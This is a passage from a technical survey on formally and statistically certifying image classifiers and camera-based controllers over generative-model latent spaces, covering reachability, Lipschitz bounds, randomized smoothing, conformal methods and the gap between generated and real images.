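Noise inputs cause more trouble when a verifier follows a system over time. A camera-based controller receives an image and chooses an action, which changes the next image. To analyse this loop, the verifier needs a network that turns the system's state into an image, and a cGAN can do this. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) compares a cGAN with a deterministic world model, which generates each image from the state alone, with no noise inputs.

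They tested both on a car braking behind a stopped vehicle and on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. For each system, they computed a reachable tube, a series of boxes that contains every state the system can reach over 20 steps. From the tube they derived an interval for the robustness, the margin by which the system meets its requirement. For the pole, this is how far the angle stays below 12 degrees. The average widths over ten starting boxes were:

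| System | Robustness interval, cGAN | Robustness interval, no noise | Ratio | Ratio of tube areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 69 | 637 |
| Car on a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The very large ratios come from one of the four systems, but the cGAN did worse on all of them.

A simple formula shows why free noise widens the bounds. Suppose the controller's action is 2s + 0.5n, where the state s lies in an interval of width w and the noise n lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The possible actions then have a range of

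2w + 0.8.

Dividing the starting states into smaller intervals reduces the first term but not the second. Dividing the noise does not help in this example either, because the verifier must still include the actions for every noise value. In a nonlinear network, dividing the noise can tighten the bounds, but it cannot remove variation that the noise actually causes.

The noise can vary freely again at each step, so the verifier has to allow for a sequence of images in which the noise pushes the system the same way 20 times in a row. This agrees with the experiments, in which the tube from the deterministic model shrank along with the starting box, while the tube from the cGAN stayed wide even when the box covered only 1% of the starting range in each dimension.

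The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of noise, because Geng and colleagues also trained the two generators differently, and the deterministic model's images were more accurate, with a mean squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. Without noise, the certificate also covers only one image per state. That is enough if the state determines the image, as Geng and colleagues assume for their systems, but on a real road the same state can produce different images as the light changes.

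Even without noise, verifying a large set of starting states takes a lot of computation. Halving all four state variables of the pole on a cart turns one box into 16, each of which requires a new tube. Geng and colleagues therefore divide one variable at a time. For boxes that appear undecided only because the bounds are loose, their method compares the possible cuts by simulating the system from the centre of each half and adding up the differences between the controller's actions in the two simulations. It then halves the variable with the largest total. The method cuts boxes that seem to contain both safe and unsafe states along the boundary between the two, which it estimates from 1,000 simulations.

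Within 800 seconds, this reduced the undecided share of the starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% for the pole. For the braking car, it left 55.55% undecided, less than any other method. The simulations only guide the cuts, so errors in them cannot produce a false certificate.

### Turning finitely many checks into a proof

Another approach uses a bound on how quickly the classifier's output can change. Let m(z) be the classifier's margin at latent vector z, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of m on the region, so that m differs between any two latent vectors there by at most L times the distance between them. If the margin at z₀ is greater than Lr, then it is positive at every latent vector in the region within distance r of z₀. A finite set of such checks certifies the whole region if every latent vector in it lies within the certified distance of a checked one.

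For the moving dot, neither pixel changes faster than 2 per unit of α, so the smaller of the two values doesn't either. That smaller value is 0 at all five checks, made at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every point on the path is within 0.1 of a check, so the value cannot exceed 0.2, which proves that it stays below 0.25. The four evenly spaced checks that the first toy detector passed would not count as a proof under this rule. Its score at α = 1/3 is about 0.083, so that check covers a distance of only 0.04.

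The proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on L, so an estimate from samples, such as Yuan and colleagues' constant C, is not enough. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021), Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis compute such a bound with zonotopes. For a piecewise-linear generator, the largest possible rate of change is the largest norm of its Jacobian J over the region. They bound this norm by bounding the products Jᵀu for all vectors u of length at most 1 in a suitable norm.

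A forward pass through the generator first determines which ReLUs are always on, always off or unstable within the region. A backward pass then starts with the set of all vectors u. At an affine layer, it multiplies the set by the transposed weights. At a ReLU, it multiplies by the slope, which is 1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off, and may be either if it is unstable. The method encloses all the resulting vectors in a zonotope and continues to the previous layer. An upper bound on the length of the vectors in the last zonotope is also an upper bound on L. Jordan and Dimakis applied the method to VAEs and to a convolutional GAN.

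Enclosing slopes in a convex set introduces less error than enclosing images in one. The average of two images can look like a double exposure, but the average of two slopes is never steeper than the steeper one, so taking the convex hull of the slopes does not increase the bound. The remaining error comes from the zonotope enclosing more than the convex hull.

The bound must account for the classifier as well as the generator, since either can change quickly. Multiplying separate bounds for the two networks is valid but often loose, and bounding the margin of the composed network directly can be tighter. A loose bound is more tolerable on a line than in a higher-dimensional region. If the bound is three times too large, a line needs about three times as many checks, but a five-dimensional grid needs 3⁵, or 243, times as many.

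### A limit on every classifier

All these methods can fail because the bounds are too loose or the calculation takes too long. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a theorem that gives a reason why the property itself must often be false for large regions. The theorem applies to any classifier, but assumes that images come from a generator whose latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution.

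The simplest case has two answers, each of which the classifier gives for half of all latent vectors. The proof uses a geometric fact about the normal distribution. If one widens a set by a distance t in every direction, its probability grows, and it grows least if the set is a half-space, everything on one side of a hyperplane. Widening the set of vectors with one answer therefore captures at least a certain share of those with the other. Applying this to both answers gives

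Pr[an answer change lies within latent distance t of z] ≥ 2Φ(t) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The right-hand side is about 68% for t = 1, 95% for t = 2 and 99.7% for t = 3. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, the corresponding images are at most Lt apart. The smoother the generator, the smaller the change to the image that is enough to alter the answer. The full theorem also covers more than two answers and answers with unequal probabilities.

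This bound does not depend on the number of latent dimensions, but that number affects which distances count as large. With 64 dimensions, a typical latent vector has a length of about 8, so a distance of 2 is a quarter of the way to the origin. Yet at most 4.6% of latent vectors can have a ball of radius 2 around them in which the classifier's answer never changes. No verifier can certify a larger share, and training or smoothing the classifier over latent balls cannot raise the limit as long as the two answers remain equally common.

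The theorem's limit is looser for rare attributes. If a detector labels 2% of latent vectors "bald", at most about 52% of vectors can have a surrounding ball of radius 2 in which the label never changes. At radius 4, the limit falls to about 2.6%.

A long latent path can still be certifiable, because the theorem guarantees that the classifier's output changes nearby in some direction, but not necessarily in every direction. For example, a classifier whose output depends only on whether the first of 64 latent coordinates is positive meets the 2Φ(t) − 1 bound exactly, but its output never changes along the other 63 axes. A region that extends only along those axes can be certified at any size. A large region is therefore more likely to be certifiable if it follows changes that should not affect the output, such as pose, than if it extends equally in all directions.

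The theorem counts changes in the classifier's answer, which are not always mistakes. A ball around the latent vector of a face without glasses may contain vectors that produce the same face with glasses. A glasses detector should change its answer for those vectors, so requiring a constant answer throughout the ball would be the wrong specification.

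## Are sampling and randomized smoothing a good substitute for proof?

Following a path through a network can exhaust a graphics card's memory, and covering a region of latent space takes even more computation. Running the network on one image takes far less, and sampling, randomized smoothing and conformal methods all derive guarantees from many such runs. Each guarantee has a small stated probability of being wrong, and smoothing also replaces the original classifier with a different one.

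### What a sample can establish

Suppose a classifier is right on k of n random points of a latent path. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share runs from l to u, where

Pr[Bin(n, l) ≥ k] = β/2 and Pr[Bin(n, u) ≤ k] = β/2.

Here Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p, and β is the permitted probability of error. The interval excludes only shares that would make the observed count very unlikely. If the sample contains no failures, then u = 1 and the first equation becomes lⁿ = β/2.

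Mirman and colleagues required a width of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, so β is 0.0001. Without failures, l must reach 0.998, which takes

n = ln(0.00005)/ln(0.998) ≈ 4,947 samples.

Sampling takes many more samples if the classifier is right on only part of the path. For large samples, the width of the confidence interval is about 2 × 3.89 × √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is the true share of the path classified correctly, n is the number of samples, and 3.89 is the number of standard deviations for 99.99% confidence. If P is near one half, a width of 0.002 takes about 3.8 million samples.

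Raising the confidence takes fewer extra samples than narrowing the interval. If each interval has 99.99% confidence, the guarantee still allows for an average of 0.4 wrong intervals among the 4,000 in the comparison on faces. To be 99.99% confident that all 4,000 are right, one can divide β by 4,000. This raises the number of samples needed per interval, when none fail, from about 5,000 to about 9,100. Halving the interval's width doubles the number of samples when none fail and quadruples it when the failure rate is near one half.

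No finite sample can prove that a path contains no failure. If the classifier fails on a share η of the path, n random points all miss the failures with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. For example, if the failing stretch covers one ten-thousandth of the path, 5,000 samples all miss it about 61% of the time. More samples shrink the stretch that could go undetected, but the lower limit l stays below 1 for every n.

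Sampling is often still the sensible choice because it needs only ordinary runs of the network. It works with any architecture and needs memory for only a few images at a time. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of latent dimensions, so about 5,000 samples without a failure give the same interval for a five-dimensional region as for a line.

Sampling also finds common faults quickly. If the classifier fails on 1% of a path, 917 random points will include at least one failure with probability 99.99%. Each failure found is a genuine counterexample, so it makes sense to sample before running a verifier. But sampling is a poor substitute for proof when an adversary can choose the image.

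### Taking a majority vote in latent space

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the pixels. Their theorem makes no assumptions about the function being smoothed, so it also applies to f∘G, the generator and classifier joined together. The smoothed classifier is then

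g(z) = the most probable answer of f(G(z + ε)), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every latent dimension.

Suppose A is the most probable answer at z, with probability at least p > 1/2. Moving the latent vector by s centres the noise on z + s, which can lower the probability of A. The certificate has to allow for the worst arrangement of answers consistent with p.

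Moving the centre makes points ahead of z, in the direction of s, more likely and points behind it less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on a point's position along s. In the worst case, therefore, the points with answer A fill a half-space that lies as far back as possible. For this half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of z, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖s‖ ahead of the new centre, so the probability of A is

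Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖s‖/σ).

This is above one half as long as

‖s‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

Nobody can calculate the exact probability of A for a large network, so p is a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from random samples. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the network classifies every sample as A, the radius at 99.9% confidence is 2.46σ with 1,000 samples and 3.81σ with 100,000.

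### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

For example, the first toy detector's latent number z runs from −1 to 1, and the detector is wrong when z lies between −0.25 and 0.25. With σ = 0.5, about 62% of the noisy copies fall outside that range even at z = 0, so the majority vote is right on the whole path.

At z = −1, the detector is right on 94% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.77. The certificate therefore reaches z = −0.23, where the original detector is wrong. With exact probabilities, five certificates centred at −1, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 1 cover the whole path. All five are correct for the smoothed classifier, but they guarantee nothing for someone who deploys the original detector.

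The vote can also make a classifier worse, because noise destroys useful detail. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the pixels of ImageNet images. Their smoothed classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy, and they certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. For a radius of 3, they needed more noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

To benefit from a latent certificate, a deployed system must find a latent code for each photograph, add noise to the code many times, generate the images, classify them and take a vote. The latent code may be unavailable for a plain GAN and is only approximate for a VAE. If the encoder maps an altered photograph to a point outside the certified ball, the certificate does not cover that photograph.

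Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a generator that takes the photograph as an input. Its latent vector describes only the change, such as different lighting, so there is no need to find a latent code for the photograph. They train the generator on pairs of pictures, for example of one scene under two lights, and apply smoothing to the latent vector.

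A deployed system, however, often receives a photograph that has already changed, so the noise adds a second change. This is easy to analyse for shifts of an image, because two shifts combine into one. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods relied on mathematical properties of this kind, which limited them to simple changes such as translation and rotation. A learned change in lighting may not have these properties.

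### Birds and flipped concepts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used smoothing to test whether concept bottlenecks make classifiers more robust in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026). A concept-bottleneck classifier first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them. They compared one with a standard classifier, both built on a ResNet-50. They used two datasets, CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes.

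All the test images came from generators, so their latent codes were known. An extra layer in each generator represented the image as a list of yes-or-no concepts, 15 for birds and 18 for RIVAL-10. This allowed two separate certificates:

- For latent changes, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the latent vector and calculated a radius.
- For concept changes, they flipped each concept with probability ρ before generating the image. The certificate gives the number of flips that cannot change the majority answer.

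They drew 1,000 noisy samples per image at 95% confidence, and averaged the results over five sets of 200 images. They kept only images on which both classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. The results for latent changes to birds were:

| Noise σ | Standard: answer kept | Standard: mean radius | Bottleneck: answer kept | Bottleneck: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
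| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

The bottleneck did not give a larger radius at any noise level. The mean radius includes only images whose answer stayed the same, so the largest means in the table leave out about 40% of the images.

On RIVAL-10, both classifiers kept every answer and had a mean certified radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.10. With ten classes and 1,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.251, so these radii reflect the sample size more than the classifiers. With 100,000 samples, the limit would be about 0.385.

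Almost no bird images had a concept certificate against even one flip. At ρ = 0.10, both classifiers kept about 95% of their answers, but the mean number of certified flips was 0.002 for the standard classifier and 0.001 for the bottleneck. On RIVAL-10, the means were 1.83 and 1.82.

A certificate against one flip requires a very large majority. Suppose 6% of the noisy samples give a different answer from the majority. All of them could be among the 10% of samples in which one particular concept was flipped, where they would make up 60% of the group. If someone flips that concept in the original image, the group grows to 90% of the samples, so the share of different answers rises to 54% and the majority changes.

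Loose bounds do not fully explain the poor results for birds. In a test without smoothing, flipping one random concept changed the answer for 42.7% of images with the standard classifier and 45.0% with the bottleneck.

### Fair treatment along an attribute direction

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, apply smoothing to a latent path and avoid the problem of approximate codes. Their method, LASSI, concerns individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive the same answer. Two people count as similar if they differ only in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone. For a photograph with latent code z₀, the similar people are those on the segment

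z₀ + ta, with t from −1 to 1,

where a is an attribute vector, calculated in the same way as the one for the moustache.

The generative model is Glow, a normalizing flow. Its encoder and generator are exact inverses, so every photograph has a code that reproduces it exactly. If the generator produces a picture of a person from a point on the segment, the encoder maps that picture back to the same point. The certificate therefore applies to a system that takes pictures as input.

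The guarantee has two parts. A network R first turns the latent code into a representation, a list of 512 numbers. Center smoothing, a version of randomized smoothing for outputs that are not classes, then adds noise to t, finds a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations, and uses the ball's centre as the smoothed output. It also calculates a distance d_cs such that, with probability at least 99%, the smoothed outputs for all similar people lie within d_cs of the output for the original photograph.

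Ordinary randomized smoothing then gives a radius d_rs within which the final classifier's answer does not change, with probability at least 99.9%. If

d_cs < d_rs,

everyone on the segment receives the same answer. Adding the two error probabilities gives an overall confidence of at least 98.9%. The two links also allow a division of labour, in which one organisation supplies the representation and another trains its own classifier on it.

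LASSI trains R to map similar people close together. Peychev and colleagues tested it on 312 CelebA photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, with a classifier that detects smiling. The averages over five runs were:

| Attribute varied | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: certified | LASSI: accuracy | LASSI: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3% | 0.6% | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| Youth | 86.3% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 98.8% |
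| Blond hair | 86.3% | 3.4% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 86.3% | 0.4% | 85.6% | 91.3% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair together | 86.2% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Certification took up to six seconds per photograph. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, the certified share for pale skin was lower, at 70.6%.

Classifiers with ordinary training may have treated many more people consistently than the method could certify. For pale skin, the method certified only 0.6%, but 78.4% of photographs received the same answer at both ends of the segment as at the original point, so the true share of people treated consistently could be anywhere up to about 78%. With ordinary training, d_cs averaged about 33 on validation images. To certify such a distance at the noise level used, the classifier would have had to give one answer on more than 99.9% of noisy copies. LASSI makes the classifier more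 consistent and also makes consistency easier to prove.

Testing the ends of the segments also revealed apparent errors in the certificates. Peychev and colleagues checked 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed. In eight of them, one certified photograph had a different answer at an end of its segment. One photograph in 312 is about 0.3%, well within the permitted 1.1%, but a deterministic certificate from a sound verifier would allow no such cases.

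Adding noise only along the attribute vector is essential. The vector for pale skin has a length of 11.5 in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Certifying every direction out to that distance would require a σ of at least 3, even if 100,000 samples all agreed. If the latent values follow a standard normal distribution, a σ of 3 is three times their standard deviation, and the generated faces would probably be unrecognisable. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) also restricts the noise to chosen directions in a GAN's latent space, and allows a different noise level for each direction.

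### Conformal reachability

Conformal methods use a sample to construct a set that contains most of a network's outputs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) added such a method to the verifier NNV. The method trains a small surrogate network to imitate the original and calculates a set that contains all of the surrogate's outputs. It then compares the two networks on random calibration inputs and enlarges the set to allow for the differences. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, the tool reports that the property holds.

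In the experiments, the guarantee was at least 99.9% confidence that the set covers at least 99.9% of new outputs. This took 9,230 calibration inputs, just enough to ignore the largest difference and use the second largest as the limit. If more than 0.1% of all inputs exceeded this limit, the chance of seeing at most one of them in the calibration sample would be below 0.1%.

The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. For a latent path sampled uniformly, it would cover at least 99.9% of the values of α, but an adversary could still choose one of the uncovered values. Tumlin and colleagues tested three properties of the object detector TinyYOLO and verified each in 111 to 132 seconds. The tool labels both these results and its deterministic proofs UNSAT, so a user has to check which mode produced them.

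For a single yes-or-no property, plain sampling is simpler than a conformal set, and 6,905 sampled points without a failure give the same confidence and coverage. A conformal set is more useful when the output has many parts or when a later analysis needs the whole set. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel. If each pixel had its own guarantee, the error probabilities would add up. Using one set for the whole output avoids this.

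They also replace the surrogate network with a step that clips outputs to the convex hull of sampled outputs, which needs no extra training. This hull avoids the double-exposure problem because it averages scores instead of images, and the score lists in which a given class scores highest form a convex set.

For a single latent path, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Main cost | What the certificate covers |
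|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Bounds on the share of correct answers, at a stated confidence | Independent samples from the chosen distribution | About 5,000 to 3.8 million runs for a width of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence | The original classifier on generated images |
| Latent smoothing | The same answer everywhere within a radius, at a stated confidence | Gaussian noise and a latent code for each photograph | Thousands of runs per certificate, and repeated runs in use | The smoothed classifier |
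| Conformal reachability | A set that contains most outputs, at a stated confidence | New inputs follow the calibration distribution | Thousands of runs, plus the construction and checking of the set | The original network on most inputs |
| Path propagation | Proof for every point, or certain bounds on a share | Suitable layers, such as piecewise-linear ones, and exact arithmetic | Memory and time that grow with the number of path pieces | The original classifier on generated images |

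## What does a certificate say about real images?

A deterministic certificate for a latent path is a statement about images that the generator produces. People usually want to know whether the classifier would answer correctly if the person in the photograph really turned their head. The answer can be "no" even though the certificate is valid, because the two statements differ in several ways:

- The path starts at the reconstruction G(z₀), and the classifier may treat the photograph x₀ differently.
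- A real picture of the half-turned head may lie outside the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce.
- Some generated images may be so unrealistic that the classifier's answer on them does not matter. They can make a proof fail for no good reason.
- The correct answer may change along the path, for example if a beard grows along with the moustache. The specification then demands the wrong output.

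Researchers accept these gaps because they have no alternative. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method mathematically describes all the images a camera-based system might encounter.

### A misclassified photograph next to a certified path

The moving-dot generator produces a path from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose a detector confirms that an image has at most one dot whenever the score

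m(x) = 0.04 − min(x₁, x₂)

is positive. The darker pixel is exactly 0 on the whole path, so the score is 0.04 everywhere and ExactLine certifies the path. Now let the photograph be (1, 0.05), a bright dot with a little stray light in the other pixel. The encoder maps it to α = 0, and the generator rebuilds it as (1, 0). No pixel differs by more than 0.05, but the photograph's score is −0.01, so the detector gets it wrong.

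If no pixel changes by more than 0.05, the value of the darker pixel changes by at most 0.05, and so does the score. So if the score is above 0.05 on the whole path, it stays positive for every image within 0.05 of the path. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.04 to 0.06 makes the score high enough, and all of these images then score at least 0.01.

A verifier can check this directly if it adds a free error to each pixel:

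f(G(z(α)) + e), with −0.05 ≤ eᵢ ≤ 0.05 for every pixel i.

The set of images is now a tube around the path. If the dot's path is cut at α = 0.5, one pixel is exactly 0 throughout each half. With the added error, that pixel lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the other lies between −0.05 and 1.05. The darker pixel cannot exceed 0.05, so two boxes are enough to prove the property for the threshold of 0.06. For the threshold of 0.04, the verifier could return the photograph itself as a counterexample.

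The tube is much harder to certify for a face. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and each can have its own error, so the set is no longer a line and ExactLine cannot sort its cuts. ApproxLine could turn its segments into widened boxes at the image layer, but it would then have to propagate them through the whole classifier with interval arithmetic. The margin needed also grows with the number of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of 12,288 values with weights of ±0.01, an error of 0.05 in every value can lower the score by 6.1.

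An error of 0.05 is larger than 8/255 (about 0.03), the largest pixel change in the 60,000 robustness tasks mentioned at the start. Actual reconstruction errors can be much larger, for instance where the generator draws the edge of dark hair one pixel too far to the left.

The starting photograph alone does not need a tube, since anyone can run the classifier on it. A normalizing flow also removes the gap between the photograph and the start of the path, because it reconstructs every photograph exactly. *VeriFlow* (2024) places a flow before a classifier of 10 by 10 pixel digits. But a flow does not ensure that the images between two photographs match what a camera would record.

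### How far are real images from the generated ones?

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) measured the coverage of a generator used to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers, and produces the view of the runway as an 8 by 16 pixel image. For each image in the training data, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce. These distances give the share of the data that lies within any given distance of the generator's range.

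These distances are also the widths that a tube would need. They describe only the conditions in the data, which came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety. A certificate for such a generator covers fewer images and is probably easier to obtain.

Wong and Kolter set out what a learned set of changes should satisfy. With their generator g and a latent vector z for the change, the set for a photograph x is

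S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

They judge it on pairs of real pictures, x and a changed version x̃, by two criteria:

- **Necessary subset:** some image in S(x) lies within a small distance δ of x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** random latent vectors from the set give x̃ a high enough average probability.

A deterministic certificate depends on the necessary subset property, because a proof about S(x) does not cover changes outside S(x). The likelihood matters for certificates about a share of the set, which are of little use if nearly all the probability falls on changes that rarely happen.

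Wong and Kolter use a conditional VAE, which has three networks. The encoder takes the original image and the changed one and outputs a distribution over latent vectors. The prior network predicts that distribution from the original alone. The generator reconstructs the changed image from the original and a latent vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the two distributions.

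Their first theorem shows why this helps with the necessary subset property. Suppose the average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's cloud is E, and a share q of the cloud lies within some radius of its centre. Then at least one vector within that radius has a squared error of at most E/q, since otherwise the average would exceed E. If the prior network's cloud is nearly the same, that vector is also close to the prior's centre, and so inside S(x) for a moderate ε.

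The theorem applies to pairs on which the trained networks achieve a low error, so it guarantees nothing about new photographs. Wong and Kolter therefore measured the error on test images. For twelve kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 pictures, including fog, snow and blur, the mean squared error was 0.005, and for changes in lighting it was 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical difference of 0.07 per pixel. A tube of width 0.05 around the closest image found would not contain such a picture.

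Neither criterion limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter point out that the average error can approach zero while the error at a single latent vector grows without limit. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which is reasonable for defending against attacks. At the largest radius, some of their lighting changes cast dark shadows that obscured the objects.

The certificates come from randomized smoothing in latent space, with a 0.1% chance of error for each image. A radius of 3.9 contains half of the encoded corruptions, including most cases of defocus blur and JPEG compression. With the strongest noise, the method certified correct answers at this radius for 39.4% of test images. At a radius of 10.2, which contains three quarters of the corruptions, it certified no images. In a harder task, labelling the material at each pixel under changing light, it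 certified 12.4% of pixels at the median radius, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 30.7%.

### Realistic images and correct labels

Generated images still differ from real ones, even though generators have improved. In an experiment from *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), current image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. Many of the copies looked photorealistic, but a classifier could separate them from the photographs with very high confidence. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) concludes that generated images are much further from natural ones than researchers had thought.

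Certificates may still carry over to real images even if a network can be trained to spot generated ones, because that network can rely on traces that other classifiers ignore. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a clear gap between real and generated CIFAR-10 images when a network was trained to tell them apart, but significant overlap in the features of an ordinary image classifier. Comparing how the certified classifier itself responds to real and generated images is therefore more informative than training a separate network to distinguish them.

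An unrealistic image can still be a fair test. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. For an animal classifier, a strangely coloured dog is valid but a car is not. They examined five test-image generators on three classification tasks. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid and agreed with human judges in 78% of cases.

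Riccio and Tonella also found that valid images did not always keep their expected label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore measures validity and label preservation separately. Both matter for a certificate. If a path turns a 3 into an 8, a proof that the classifier outputs "3" along the whole path shows that it misclassifies the 8.

### A model of the data in front of the network

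When a search for counterexamples can use any combination of pixel values, it often returns an image that looks like static. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, restrict the search to images that a VAE's decoder can produce by placing the decoder in front of the tested network. The properties they check are not tied to a particular starting image. For example, a clothing classifier must rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it predicts "sneaker". With the decoder in place, this must hold for every latent vector whose coordinates all lie between −c and c.

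They tested 20 such properties of a clothing classifier with four attack methods and three verifiers, running each tool five times per property. They also tested ten properties of DroNet, a network with more than 475,000 neurons that steers a drone. These say, for example, that the drone should not turn sharply when the predicted probability of a collision is low. Here they used only the attack PGD, which follows the gradient towards a violation, because the verifiers could not handle networks of this size. The number of runs that found a counterexample fell in the cases below:

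| Network and attack | Runs | No model | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, DeepFool | 100 | 74 | 56 | – |
| Clothing, PGD | 100 | 85 | 71 | – |
| Drone, PGD | 50 | 50 | 28 | 9 |

The counterexamples also looked more like real pictures when the attacks used a generative model. Attacks without one produced static, while attacks with one produced recognisable shoes and trousers, or roads and trees. Toledo and colleagues measured this by having a separate VAE rebuild each image and scoring how similar the result was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. For clothing, using a generative model raised the median score from below 0.1 to above 0.6. For the drone, images scored at most 0.11 without a model and at least 0.42 with one.

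The improvement is clear, but the score is a poor measure of realism. Most clothing counterexamples scored higher than the median real test image, though they cannot be more realistic than real images. The score is higher for pictures that a VAE can rebuild easily, including the smooth pictures that VAEs produce. Decoders with only one or two latent numbers scored slightly higher than larger ones, although their images were less varied. Toledo and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and left tests with independent viewers to future work.

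They also argue that if a property has counterexamples only without the generative model, those counterexamples are probably irrelevant. The drone results show why this is risky. The search found violations of six properties with the VAE and of two with the GAN, so for at least four properties, someone using only the GAN would have dismissed violations that the VAE could produce.

The decoder also made some proofs possible. The verifier nnenum succeeded in 25 runs, probably five properties proved five times each, whereas no verifier had proved any property for unrestricted inputs. The decoder was kept small to suit the verifiers, with only two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. The proofs therefore cover only a two-dimensional set of images, a very small part of what clothing can look like.

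### Shifts in the specification and sigmoids in the generator

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, combine Wong and Kolter's conditional VAE with a deterministic verifier. For a photograph x, the specification requires the correct answer on every image that the generator can make from x with a latent vector of size at most δ. Their generators end in a sigmoid layer, which they keep instead of replacing it with a clip. They handle it by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method that tightens a relaxation only where it causes trouble:

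1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask the verifier Marabou for a proof based on this relaxation. If it succeeds, the property holds.
3. If it returns a counterexample, compare the outputs it assigns to the sigmoids with the true values. If they match, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise, add tighter bounds that exclude the false values, and return to step 2.

Each new bound consists of two straight pieces that meet at or very near the curve. For example, suppose a sigmoid's input x lies between −2 and 2, and the counterexample assigns it an output of 0.6 at x = 1. The true value is 0.731, but the first relaxation allows anything down to about 0.43. The verifier can add the lower bound

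y ≥ 0.73 + 0.24(x − 1) for x ≤ 1, and y ≥ 0.73 + 0.15(x − 1) for x > 1.

This lower bound lies below the sigmoid on the whole range, so the method remains sound, and the bound rules out the false output. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 sigmoids, so tightening all of them from the start would make the problem much larger.

The gains were moderate. For sheared digits and the smallest pair of networks, linear bounds alone certified an average δ of up to 0.104. Branch and bound raised this to 0.139, and refinement to 0.157, while the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the method certified the following numbers out of 100 correctly classified images:

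| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

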